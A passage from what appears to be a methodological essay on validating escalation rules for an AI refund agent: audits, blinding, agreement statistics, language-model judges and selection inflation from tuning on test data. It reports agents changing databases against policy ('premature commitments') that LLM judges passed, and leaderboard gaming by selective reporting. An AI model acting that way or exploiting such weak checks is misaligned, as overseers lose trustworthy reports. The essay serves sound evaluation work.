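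In the extreme case, evaluators verify only the positives. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises two studies of police officers' ability to recognise drug use because the researchers ran toxicology tests only on people who had failed the officers' assessment. A refund team that investigated only escalated claims would find a catch rate of 100% for any rule that caught at least one error, because it would never find the errors the rule missed.

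Using a weaker check for the remaining cases causes differential verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal lung scans. Only 57 had the reference test, an angiogram. For the other 74, the researchers relied on follow-up, which showed no sign of a clot. The equivalent for refunds would be to investigate escalated claims by phone but count settled claims as correct if nobody complained.

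A random audit avoids both problems. The company saves the agent's proposed decision on every claim, including those it escalates, and randomly selects escalated and settled claims with known probabilities. An investigator then establishes whether each proposal was right, without knowing whether the agent escalated the claim. If the audit probability is 20% for escalated claims and 10% for settled ones, the results would on average be as follows.

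| Group | Claims | Audited | Found wrong | Found right | Weight | Estimated wrong | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 250 | 50 | 16 | 34 | 5 | 80 | 170 |
| Settled by the agent | 750 | 75 | 2 | 73 | 10 | 20 | 730 |

The raw audit gives a catch rate of 16/18, or 89%, which is too high because it over-represents escalated claims. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each audited claim 1/π times, where π is the claim's probability of being audited. A settled claim has a one-in-ten chance of being audited and counts ten times if it is, so on average it counts once. The weighted catch rate is 80/(80 + 20) = 80%, which is the true value.

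*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact estimates rather than ranges under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded information, whether a case has a label must not depend on what the label would be, and every kind of case must have a real chance of receiving a label. An ordinary log violates the second condition and perhaps the first. A random audit meets both because the company sets the probabilities.

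The weighted estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. In this example, the catch rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, mostly because only about two of the 20 missed errors reach the investigator. There is a 12% chance that none does, in which case the estimated catch rate is 100%. Auditing 300 settled claims instead of 75 would reduce the standard error to about six points and cost another £900, at £4 per claim. Continuing the original audit for ten similar months would reduce the standard error to under four points.

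*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) found a similar need for large samples when auditing labels that an AI system had assigned to records. It recommends checking both flagged and unflagged records, because the common practice of checking only flagged ones does not detect the bias that matters in that setting. In one scenario, a pilot audit of 400 records contained only four misses, and the method returned no verdict.

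The company should draw the sample with a random number generator rather than ask the agent to choose. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) gave agents a policy of sending about 1% or 0.5% of customer requests to human review, at random and regardless of content. As the title indicates, agents are poor at choosing randomly. If their choices follow a pattern in the requests, the true audit probabilities are unknown and the weights are wrong.

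### Expert judgement: blinding, codebooks and agreement

The quality of an audit depends on the person who labels the cases. Blinding that person means withholding the rule's output and anything that reveals it, such as the queue in which a claim arrived. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, found that only two studies reported whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other. In 10 of the 18, a test that the blood test was compared with was also part of the reference standard. This is the same incorporation bias that affected the hospital sepsis alerts.

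It's harder to decide whether to hide the rule's inputs as well. A refund auditor may be unable to judge a claim without seeing its size. *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol*, a plan for testing a heart-failure rule, handles this in two steps. An expert panel first decides whether each patient has heart failure, without seeing the rule's four items, such as ankle swelling, or the result of the blood test under study. The panel then receives the rule's items and says whether they change its view. A refund team could do the same with the risk score's components, and the number of changed verdicts would show how much the labels depend on them.

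The auditors also need a codebook that defines each label and settles awkward cases before labelling starts. For example, it should specify whether the agent's proposal counts as right, wrong or neither if a customer withdraws a claim halfway through. Without a written answer, each auditor will make one up, and someone who knows the rule may choose the answer that makes the rule look better.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) documents the whole procedure. Two people labelled 120 simulated customer-service conversations for whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with policy, and whether it was right to change or not change the database. They did not see the agent's model, the answer key or any automatic evaluator's verdict. They worked separately from a frozen codebook, then met to resolve their disagreements (adjudication). They settled 80 of the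 360 labels this way, recorded a reason for each, and kept the original labels. Im could therefore repeat the analysis using only the labels on which both people had independently agreed, and the main conclusions held. The two annotators were not fully independent, because one was Im and the other was a colleague from the same company.

The share of identical labels is a poor measure of agreement, because two people who both answer "sound" almost every time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

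κ = (p_a − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. Suppose two auditors label the same 100 refund decisions. Both call 80 sound and 6 wrong, and each calls a further 7 wrong that the other considers sound. They agree on 86%. Each calls 13% wrong, so p_e = 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.774, and κ = (0.86 − 0.774)/(1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38.

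Kappa depends strongly on how common each label is. If the auditors had agreed on 43 sound decisions and 43 wrong ones, with the same 14 disagreements, p_e would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.72. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that Im also reports, estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average rate at which the two auditors give one of the labels. For the original 100 decisions, AC1 is 0.82.

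Neither number is enough on its own for the refund team. Between them, the auditors called 20 decisions wrong, but they agreed on only six of those. A catch rate computed from one auditor's labels could therefore be very different from one computed from the other's. The low kappa reflects this better than the high AC1 does. Im's results for policy compliance are similar. After the annotators met to clarify the definition, raw agreement rose from 65% to 74% and AC1 from 0.32 to 0.60, but kappa stayed at about 0.31 because both annotators had begun to answer "compliant" more often.

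High agreement shows that labels are reproducible, but the labels can still be wrong. For example, two auditors who accept the same forged courier email will agree on the wrong label. To check for such errors, the team can take a few claims that both auditors called sound and investigate them more thoroughly, such as by calling the courier.

### A written policy that other people apply

Labels can also come from a written policy, as in the conformance tests described earlier. These labels are independent of the rule's implementation if the labeller works from the policy text alone. They are less independent if the labeller also wrote the rule, because the labeller will interpret an ambiguous clause the same way in both the labels and the rule.

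*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tests rules that allow an agent's attempted commands, warn about them, block them or send them for review. Yang wrote the rules and also labelled the 300 test scenarios, using a written four-step rubric. The paper calls this risk "self-refereeing" and adds 630 scenarios written after a version of the rules was frozen. However, when a new scenario exposed a gap, Yang added a rule and kept the scenario in the test. The rules gave the right verdict on 96.7% of the 630, but Yang says this figure should not be read as performance on unseen cases.

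Publishing the rubric makes a more independent test possible because outsiders can apply it. Yang expects outside annotators to reach a kappa above 0.7 on verdicts but has not measured this. Im's annotators also had a policy document, and their initial kappa on compliance was only 0.32. A company that handles refunds could ask its finance department to apply the policy to a sample of claims before anyone tunes the rule, and treat disagreements as a sign of where the policy is unclear.

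### Language models as judges

Expert labels cost money, so many developers ask a language model to read a transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. This model can be a useful judge if it has information that the escalation rule lacks. It introduces circularity when the rule relies on the same model or a closely related one.

Suppose a model recognises 70 of the agent's 100 wrong settlements and misses the other 30 because of forged emails. The rule escalates whatever the model flags, and the same model labels the test cases. It labels the 30 missed settlements as sound, so the rule's reported catch rate is 100%, when the true rate is 70%. Even if the designer never saw a test label, the criterion has leaked into the rule, because the same model decides both what to escalate and what counts as an error.

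Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in search engines in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They took the 60 best entries from a 2024 search evaluation and compared human grades with those of UMBRELA, a language-model judge. The human and UMBRELA grades disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs. The researchers then used UMBRELA's grades to reorder each system's results and graded the reordered results with UMBRELA again. Disagreement rose to 18%. With UMBRELA's grades, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. With human grades, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

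Reordering improved the results according to the human grades, so the judge was worth using inside the systems, but it could no longer be used to grade them. Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping some models solely for evaluation, although different models may still share training data and therefore mistakes. They also warn against having people merely check a model's labels, because people who see a model's answer first tend to accept it even when it is wrong. A team can measure this by inserting deliberately wrong labels and counting how many the checkers correct.

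A judge with no connection to the rule can also be wrong. Im ran agents through 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service that scores episodes by comparing the final database with an answer key. A GPT-4.1-mini judge saw the conversation and the agent's actions but not the key. It agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of episodes and passed 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. Checking only the judge's consistency would have revealed almost nothing wrong, because it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice.

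The human labels show that the errors ran mostly in one direction. Weighted to represent all episodes, the judge passed about 40% that the annotators considered failures and failed about 2% that they considered successes. The annotators confirmed 11 premature commitments, in which the agent changed the database when policy required it to refuse. Im tested several judges on these with full transcripts:

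| Judge | Premature commitments passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy document made the strongest judge much stricter but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. The exact rates may not carry over to other judges, because there were only eleven cases and all three models come from one company. Still, the results are enough to show that a judge needs to be checked against human labels on the errors that matter most. An escalation rule should prevent these same errors, so a judge that passes them would count the rule's failures as successes.

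Im also tried a simple check that uses no model. It compares whether a task called for a database change with whether one occurred. The check caught all 11 premature commitments, but Im counted an episode as a premature commitment only if an unexpected change had occurred. The check looks for the same thing, so it could not have missed any. A fairer test uses the 53 episodes in which the annotators judged the agent's decision about changing the database to be wrong for any reason. The check caught 24, while GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. Most of the episodes the check missed involved expected changes with the wrong content or timing.

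Random human audits let a tester use a flawed judge safely. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) combines a prediction for every episode with human labels for a random sample, and recommends this over a panel of judges if there is a budget for human labels. In the simplest form, the tester counts the errors the judge finds, then uses the weighted audit to add the errors it missed and subtract its false alarms. Suppose a judge recognises 8 of the 20 errors among the refund agent's settled claims and raises no false alarms. A 10% audit will find 1.2 of the other 12 on average, and each counts as 10, so the estimate averages 8 + 10 × 1.2 = 20. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided the company fixes the audit probabilities beforehand and draws the claims independently. A good judge makes the estimate less noisy. In this example, the standard error falls from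 about 13 with the audit alone to about 10 with the judge added.

### Two packs of traps from one harness

Another partial remedy is to compute a score on one set of test cases and record failures on another. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) does this for an index of whether an agent is ready for release. The index combines scores for the agent's behaviour, its instructions and tools, its compliance evidence and the organisation's controls. The study covers the 12 combinations of two domains (healthcare and finance), three models, and either weak or strong operating instructions and controls.

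A software harness puts each configuration through 25 turns of traps, situations designed to provoke a failure, and computes the index from the results. It then runs a separate exam of 10 turns with different traps, which determines only whether the configuration passes or fails. Eight configurations failed and four passed. Of the 32 pairs of one failing and one passing configuration, the index ranked 31 correctly and tied on the other, giving an AUROC of 0.98.

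Separate packs prevent one lucky answer from both raising the index and counting as a pass. They do not make the exam independent of the harness, which supplies both packs and grades them with the same scoring set-up. If its scoring model doesn't recognise a kind of privacy breach, agents that commit it will receive a higher index than they should and also pass the exam. The same goes for any danger the trap designers didn't think of. Bousetouane claims only that the test isn't circular "with respect to trap exposure", which is accurate, but the index and the exam still depend on the same scoring and trap design.

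The published figures also leave it unclear what the index adds. In the table of results, the behaviour score alone ranks all four passing configurations above all eight failing ones (the lowest pass is 96 and the highest failure 52.04), so its AUROC should be 1. The paper instead reports 0.80 in its comparison of predictors and uses the gap to argue that the other components help. With 12 configurations, the data would show little more than that agents which did badly on the harness's first set of traps also did badly on its second.

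The exam would be stronger if outsiders wrote its traps and people graded the answers without seeing the index. Incidents from actual use would be even more independent, but they would bring back the selective labels problem.

### Fixing the criterion before tuning

Even with good labels, a team can change which rule wins by choosing the error weights, the pass mark or the excluded cases after seeing the results.

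The confidence rule reviews 250 claims and misses 20 errors, while the risk-score rule with a threshold of 0.8 reviews 150 and misses 50. If an error costs £40, the confidence rule is cheaper, at £1,800 against £2,600. If an error costs £10, the risk-score rule is cheaper, at £1,100 against £1,200. Either cost per error might be defensible, depending on how much of the money the company recovers, so someone should set the figure before the comparison, preferably someone in finance who has no preferred rule.

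Exclusions are easy to abuse because each one sounds reasonable. Suppose the pass mark is a catch rate of 85% and the confidence rule catches 80 of 100 errors. The team notices that 10 of the 20 missed errors involved forged receipts, decides that no rule could have caught them, and removes them. The catch rate becomes 80/90, or 89%. But if 30 of the errors that the rule caught also involved forged receipts, an exclusion for forged receipts written before the test would have removed all 40. The catch rate would then be 50/60, or 83%, and the rule would fail.

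In the review of tests for newborn infection, 16 of the 18 studies appear to have set their cut-offs after seeing the results. A refund team can avoid this by recording in a dated document, before tuning begins, what counts as a wrong settlement, how long to wait for an outcome, what errors and reviews cost, which claims to exclude and what score is good enough. Exclusions should depend only on facts that someone could check without knowing what the rule did.

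If a criterion turns out to be mistaken, the team can report the score under both the original and corrected versions. Yang does this with four optional rules that recognise made-up web addresses, such as evil.com, in the test scenarios. Accuracy on the 300 scenarios is 97.0% with these rules and 95.0% without them. Yang uses the lower figure as the headline because a real deployment would not include the rules.

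## Why does choosing a rule on the test data inflate its score?

If the refund team compares several rules on the same claims and reports the best score, that score will probably be too high, even with independent labels and a criterion fixed in advance. Part of the winning rule's lead is luck, which won't repeat on new claims. Selection inflation is the amount by which the winning score overstates the rule's true performance as a result.

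### The best of twenty equal rules

The measured score of rule i is

s_i = t_i + e_i,

where t_i is the rule's true performance and e_i is the error that comes from testing on a limited number of claims. If the team chose the rule before seeing the data, e_i averages zero and the score is right on average. But picking the highest s_i favours rules with a high e_i as well as rules with a high t_i. The winner's error therefore averages more than zero, although each rule's own error averages zero.

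Suppose the team tries 20 rules, each using the agent's confidence from a different prompt. Each rule escalates a quarter of the claims and has a true catch rate of 80% on claims the agent would settle wrongly. The test set contains 100 of these bad claims. The standard error of a catch rate p measured on n bad claims is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring rule should score about 80 + 1.87 × 4 = 87.5% on the test set. (An exact calculation with whole claims gives 87.2%.) That rule will catch about 80% of the bad claims in the next month's data.

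If the pass mark is 85%, none of these rules should pass. Each has a 13% chance of reaching 85% by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 94%.

The expected inflation, in percentage points, depends on the number of rules and the number of bad claims:

| Independent rules tried | 100 bad claims | 400 bad claims | 1,600 bad claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
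| 5 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Quadrupling the number of bad claims halves the inflation, while raising the number of rules from 20 to 100 increases it by only a third. The total number of claims matters much less, because the catch rate depends only on the 100 of the 1,000 test claims that the agent would settle wrongly. With only 25 bad claims, the best of the 20 rules should score about 93%.

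These figures assume that the rules' errors are independent, but there is a limit that holds however the errors are related. If each error is normal with standard deviation σ, then for any positive number λ,

exp(λ·E[max e]) ≤ E[exp(λ·max e)] ≤ k·exp(λ²σ²/2),

where k is the number of rules. The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest of k positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms and choosing the best λ gives E[max e] ≤ σ√(2 ln k). For 20 rules and a standard error of 4 points, the limit is 9.8 points.

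If some rules are better than others, picking the highest score also tends to pick a better rule. Suppose the true catch rates vary between rules with a standard deviation of 4 points, the same as the measurement error. The best of 20 scores will then be about 1.87 × √(4² + 4²) = 10.6 points above the average, and on average half of that lead is real. With an average of 80%, the winner scores about 90.6% but truly catches about 85.3%. Trying many rules is therefore a sensible way to find a good one, but the winning score is a poor estimate of its true catch rate.

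### Why neighbouring thresholds inflate less

Twenty thresholds on the same signal are not like 20 independent rules. If a threshold of 0.90 catches 80% of bad claims and a threshold of 0.89 catches 78%, the higher threshold also catches every bad claim that the lower one does. An unusually easy set of claims raises both scores together. When one threshold catches a share p₁ of bad claims and the other a larger share p₂, the correlation between their errors is

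√(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁))),

which is 0.94 for 78% and 80%.

Luck that all the rules share can't affect which one wins, so only luck that differs between rules inflates the winner's score. If the errors in any two rules' scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with uncorrelated errors. For 20 equally good rules, a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 7.5 points to 2.4.

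Medical researchers have studied a nearly identical problem, because they often use the same patients to choose a diagnostic test's cut-off and to measure its accuracy. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) warned that this practice may make tests look too accurate and set out to measure the bias. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured it in records of real patients. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question form, and clinicians follow up people who score at or above a cut-off.

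The researchers pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies, 10% of whom had major depression, and treated this pool as the whole population. In it, a cut-off of 8 gave the highest sum of sensitivity (80.4%) and specificity (82.0%). They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, found the cut-off with the highest sum in each sample, and compared its sensitivity with the population's 80.4%.

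| Participants per sample | Expected cases of depression | Sensitivity overstated by, best cut-off in the sample | Sensitivity overstated by, cut-off fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
| 500 | 51 | 2.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 102 | 1.8 points | −0.1 points |

Specificity stayed within a percentage point of its true value at every sample size, partly because there were nine times as many people without depression as with it.

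The bottom row is close to the refund example, with about 100 bad cases among 1,000 and a true catch rate of about 80%. It suggests that tuning a single threshold inflates the catch rate by about two points, not seven. At all four sample sizes, the overstatement was between 0.4 and 0.6 of a standard error, less than the expected inflation from picking the better of two independent rules. These figures don't measure selection inflation alone, because Levis and colleagues compared each sample's result with the population's sensitivity at a cut-off of 8, not at the cut-off the sample had chosen, and lower cut-offs have higher true sensitivity. Still, even in the samples that chose 8, sensitivity was too high on average.

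The choice of cut-off was less reliable than the score. In samples of 100, the best cut-off ranged from 2 to 21, and it was 8 in only 17% of samples. In samples of 1,000, it still ranged from 5 to 11. Researchers who find an unusual cut-off often conclude that their patients need a different one, but these samples all came from the same population. A refund team that concludes it needs a threshold of 0.93 for electronics and 0.86 for clothing may be making the same mistake, especially if each category has only a few dozen bad claims.

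### Good scores on meaningless data

Inflation is much worse when the search has thousands of options. An early demonstration came from cancer research, where scientists were trying to identify tumours from the activity of a few genes. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) re-examined two widely used datasets. One had measurements of 2,000 genes in each of 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal.

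Researchers commonly picked the most useful genes using all the samples, then tested the resulting classifier by cross-validation. In cross-validation, the tester leaves out some samples, trains the classifier on the rest, predicts the ones left out, and repeats this until every sample has been left out once. Because the left-out samples had already helped to choose the genes, the test was not fair, even though the classifier never trained on the samples it was predicting.

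To measure the effect, Ambroise and McLachlan randomly shuffled the tumour and normal labels 20 times, so that no gene could predict them except by luck. Cross-validation after gene selection still gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the gene selection inside each round of cross-validation, without the left-out samples, the error was between 40% and 45%, about the same as guessing.

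With the real labels, the same correction raised one classifier's error from 6.5% to about 15% on the colon data, and from zero to about 5% on the leukaemia data. The genes were informative, but much less so than the original scores suggested. According to *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques*, "a fairly large number of publications" continued to report results with this bias.

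Neuroscientists call this problem double dipping, or circular analysis. It differs from the circular validation described above for refund labels, because it can occur even when the labels are sound. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues reanalysed brain scans from people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They tried to tell from brain activity which kind of object a person was looking at and which judgement the person was making.

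They first used all the scans to select voxels, the small blocks that make up a brain image, whose activity differed between conditions. Then they divided the scans into training and test halves. The classifier identified both the object and the judgement with over 90% accuracy, but the same analysis did equally well on random numbers. After they corrected the voxel selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%, which is chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the judgement and to about 75% for the object. The judgement result had therefore come entirely from the selection, while the object result was real but overstated.

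The researchers also checked 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and found an analysis of this kind in at least 57. They did not conclude that all of these papers' main claims were wrong, because some claims did not depend on the affected analysis and many of the distortions may have been small.

A refund team can run a similar check by randomly reassigning the 100 "settled wrongly" labels among the 1,000 claims and repeating the whole search for a rule. A rule that escalates a quarter of the claims should now catch about 25 of the 100. If the best of 20 independent rules catches 33, the search alone can add about eight points to a worthless rule's score. The rules still escalate the same claims, so the check accounts for much of the overlap between them. It only roughly estimates the inflation on the real labels, because the size of the random error in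 a rule's score depends on its catch rate.

The score can still be inflated when there are fewer options to choose from. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested a classifier on 13 standard datasets, with just two settings to tune. They compared tuning once on all the data before cross-validation with tuning separately in each round. Tuning once made the error look smaller on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. On a thyroid dataset, the apparent error was 3.7% instead of 4.3%, enough to change how the classifier compared with its competitors.

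Their study also shows that tuning for too long can make the rule itself worse. In 1,000 small simulated datasets, the cross-validated error kept falling as tuning continued. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because later adjustments fitted chance patterns in the sample. A refund team that keeps adjusting its rule after the real improvements have run out may end up with a rule that scores higher but catches fewer errors than an earlier version.

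Reusing test data can also produce the wrong ranking of methods, even when every method gets the same flawed test. Cawley and Talbot examined another common shortcut, in which researchers tune a method on the first five of many random splits of the data and reuse the typical settings on all of them. On five of the 13 datasets, this helped one method significantly more than another, though some of the advantage came from averaging the settings rather than from reusing test data. A rule with ten adjustable parameters will usually gain more from tuning on the test claims than a rule with one.

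### Choices that nobody calls tuning

Any choice that depends on the test results can cause selection inflation, whether or not the team thinks of it as tuning. Trying five prompts with four versions of a model produces 20 candidates, even if the team never changes the threshold. Running the same unchanged agent several times and reporting its best run is also selection. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, a study of ten classification methods on gene data, measures the bias from choosing the best settings separately from the bias of then choosing the best method. A team that tunes each model on development claims but uses the held-out claims to pick between models avoids only the first bias.

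Camacho (2025) points out in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* that when a team splits one dataset, the test part is independent only of what the team does after the split. If the team used all its claims to decide which risk signals to include, splitting the data later doesn't make the test claims independent of that decision.

Dropping difficult cases has a similar effect. Six samples in the colon data had somewhat doubtful labels, and when Ambroise and McLachlan removed them, the estimated selection bias almost disappeared. This did not reassure them, because a classifier should make almost no errors once all the difficult cases are gone. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* also counts removing "outliers" or regrouping cases after seeing the results as circular analysis.

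Correcting labels can inflate a score in the same way as the one-sided exclusions described earlier. If the team rechecks only the 20 errors its rule missed and relabels four borderline ones as sound, the catch rate rises from 80% to 80/96, or 83%, even if the same share of the caught errors was borderline.

Choosing the metric after seeing the results gives a rule several chances to come out ahead. If two rules are equally good and the team compares them on five unrelated measures, the new rule has a 97% chance of scoring higher on at least one. Real measures overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but it's still well above the 50% chance with one measure chosen in advance.

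Choosing when to stop collecting data can also inflate the score. A rule that truly catches 80% of bad claims has a 13% chance of reaching an 85% pass mark on 100 bad claims. If the team instead checks the score after every 25 bad claims and stops as soon as it reaches 85%, the chance of passing rises to 35%. Each check is accurate on its own, but the chance rises because the team keeps collecting after a disappointing result and stops after a good one.

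People often don't remember how many choices they made. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they lose track of which came first. Someone who repeatedly adjusts an agent's prompt and checks the test score each time could easily lose track too. A log of every run on the test claims, including abandoned ones, would at least show how many candidates were tried. That number can't be used to correct the score exactly, since the overlap between candidates is usually unknown, but a score from the first run is much stronger evidence than the same score from the eightieth.

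### How repeated use leaks the answers

So far, the list of candidate rules has been fixed before anyone sees a score. In practice, the team uses each score to decide what to try next. Each score reveals a little about the test labels, and this information can accumulate.

In an extreme case, someone who knows nothing about refunds submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 100 claims, half of which need a human. Each set scores close to 50%. The person then reverses every answer in any set that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote of the 100 sets on each claim. After the reversals, the sets match the labels about 54% of the time on average, and the majority vote has an expected score of about 79%. On new claims, the same method would still get 50%. The best single set out of 100 would have an expected score of about 63%, so using the scores to build the next submission more than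 doubles the inflation.

This is a version of an attack that Blum and Hardt (2015) describe in *The Ladder*, a paper on contest leaderboards. Nobody would develop a refund rule from random answers, but a developer who makes many small changes to a prompt and keeps those that raise the score is doing something similar, since some of those changes helped only by luck.

One defence is to restrict what the test reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, propose a procedure called Thresholdout, which uses a development set and a held-out set that only a computer can see. Each time the team submits a rule, the procedure works as follows:

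1. The computer scores the rule on both sets.
2. It compares the gap between the scores with a tolerance, adding a small random amount so that the team can't work out exactly where the limit lies.
3. If the gap is within the tolerance, the computer returns the development score. The team already knew that score, so it learns only that the rule has not badly overfitted.
4. If the gap is larger, the computer returns the held-out score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
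5. When the budget runs out, the computer stops answering.

With a tolerance of 4 points, a rule that scores 82% on development claims and 80% on held-out ones would usually receive a reported score of 82%. A rule that scores 88% on development claims and 80% on held-out ones would receive one near 80%, perhaps 79% or 81%, and would use part of the budget.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual. If no single claim can noticeably change the answers, the team can't tailor its rule to the quirks of particular claims. The procedure can answer very many questions, as long as few of them involve serious overfitting. In a simulation with random labels and 10,000 cases in each set, a conventional held-out set made a worthless classifier look over 60% accurate, while Thresholdout gave results close to the true 50%.

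Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits a leaderboard. It shows a participant only the best score so far. It updates that score only if a new submission beats it by at least a fixed step, and rounds the new score to a multiple of the step. If the step is 5 points and the best score is 80%, a new rule that gets 83% leaves the display at 80%, and the developer can't tell whether the new rule did slightly better or much worse. A rule that gets 86% changes the display to 85%.

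The method works because the displayed score can change only a few times. With a step of 5 points, it can rise at most 20 times between 0% and 100%, however many rules people submit. This allows far fewer possible sequences of feedback than exact scores for every submission would, and the feedback is nearly always the same, which gives developers little to adapt to. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on n cases, the error in the best displayed score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if participants base each submission on earlier feedback.

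Both methods were designed for test sets with thousands of cases, and neither helps much with a small one. For 20 rules and 100 bad claims, the Ladder's formula gives an error of about 0.42, or 42 points, before allowing for the constant in front. With Thresholdout, one bad claim out of 100 changes the catch rate by a whole point, and enough noise to hide that change might also hide the difference between a good rule and a mediocre one. A refund team with 100 bad claims would do better to look at the held-out results once.

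### Does reuse do much harm in practice?

The evidence from large machine-learning benchmarks is more reassuring than the theory. For years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images and kept the designs that did well. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but the models kept almost the same order, and gains on the old images generally came with even larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting the old test set, later models' gains should have shrunk on the new one. They concluded that accuracy fell probably because the new images were slightly harder, not because the old ones had been reused for years.

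Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers over a hundred Kaggle contests. Participants, who often submit many times, see their scores on a public part of the test data, and a separate private part decides the final ranking. In most contests, the public and private scores were close.

These results are strong evidence that people can reuse a test set many times without ruining it, at least when it is large. Calculations for independent candidates support much the same conclusion. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so a classifier with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.19 points. On average, the best of 1,000 equally good and independent classifiers would gain only 0.6 points by luck. Image classifiers also tend to make mistakes on the same images, which reduces the inflation further.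 With only 100 bad claims in a test set, the standard error is 4 points, and the best of five equally good and independent rules would gain more than 4 points by luck on average.

Agent tests are often small because each case takes several minutes of computing and sometimes an hour of an expert's time. An agent's developer can also read the transcript of each failure and write a new instruction for it, whereas a Kaggle contestant gets only one number for thousands of predictions. After fixes of this kind, Zabolotnii's contract for coding agents admitted none of the violations in his own cases but 44% of those in the cases Codex wrote. The Codex cases were also different in kind, so the difference doesn't measure overfitting alone. Reading failures and fixing them is normal software development, but a score on the same cases afterwards mostly measures whether the fixes work.

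Selective reporting can affect even a large test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the result they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

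It is less clear how much of the published score was luck. If 27 equally good versions each received 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard error would be about 6 rating points, and the best version would look about 13 points better than it was. With 300 votes each, it would look about 40 points better. Private testing can also find a version that people actually prefer, which is a legitimate reason to release it, and votes after the release gradually correct an inflated rating. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis. The comparison with other companies is still unfair if they could test only one version, because it sets one company's best result out of 27 against another's only result.

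A company choosing between escalation products faces the same problem. If one supplier tests a single rule on the company's sample of past claims and another tests 20, the second supplier's best score needs to be several points higher than the first supplier's score before it is evidence of a better rule.

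## How should a threshold be chosen and then tested?

Choosing a rule on one set of cases and scoring it on another removes selection inflation. The team still has to decide how cautious the choice should be and how good the held-out score must be to count as a pass. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), the procedure that Chatrath and colleagues used for their clinical audits, settles both in advance:

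1. Define what counts as success on one case.
2. Split the cases at random into a development set and a held-out set.
3. On the development set, estimate the reliability R of the agent and its reviewers together at every available threshold. Among the thresholds where the estimate is at least Y + δ, pick the cheapest. Y is the target and δ is a safety margin.
4. Freeze the threshold and every other part of the rule.
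5. Apply the rule to the held-out set and compute a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on R, a figure that exceeds the true reliability in at most 5% of samples.
6. Pass the rule only if the bound is at least Y. If the rule fails, the team may not adjust it and score it again on the same cases.

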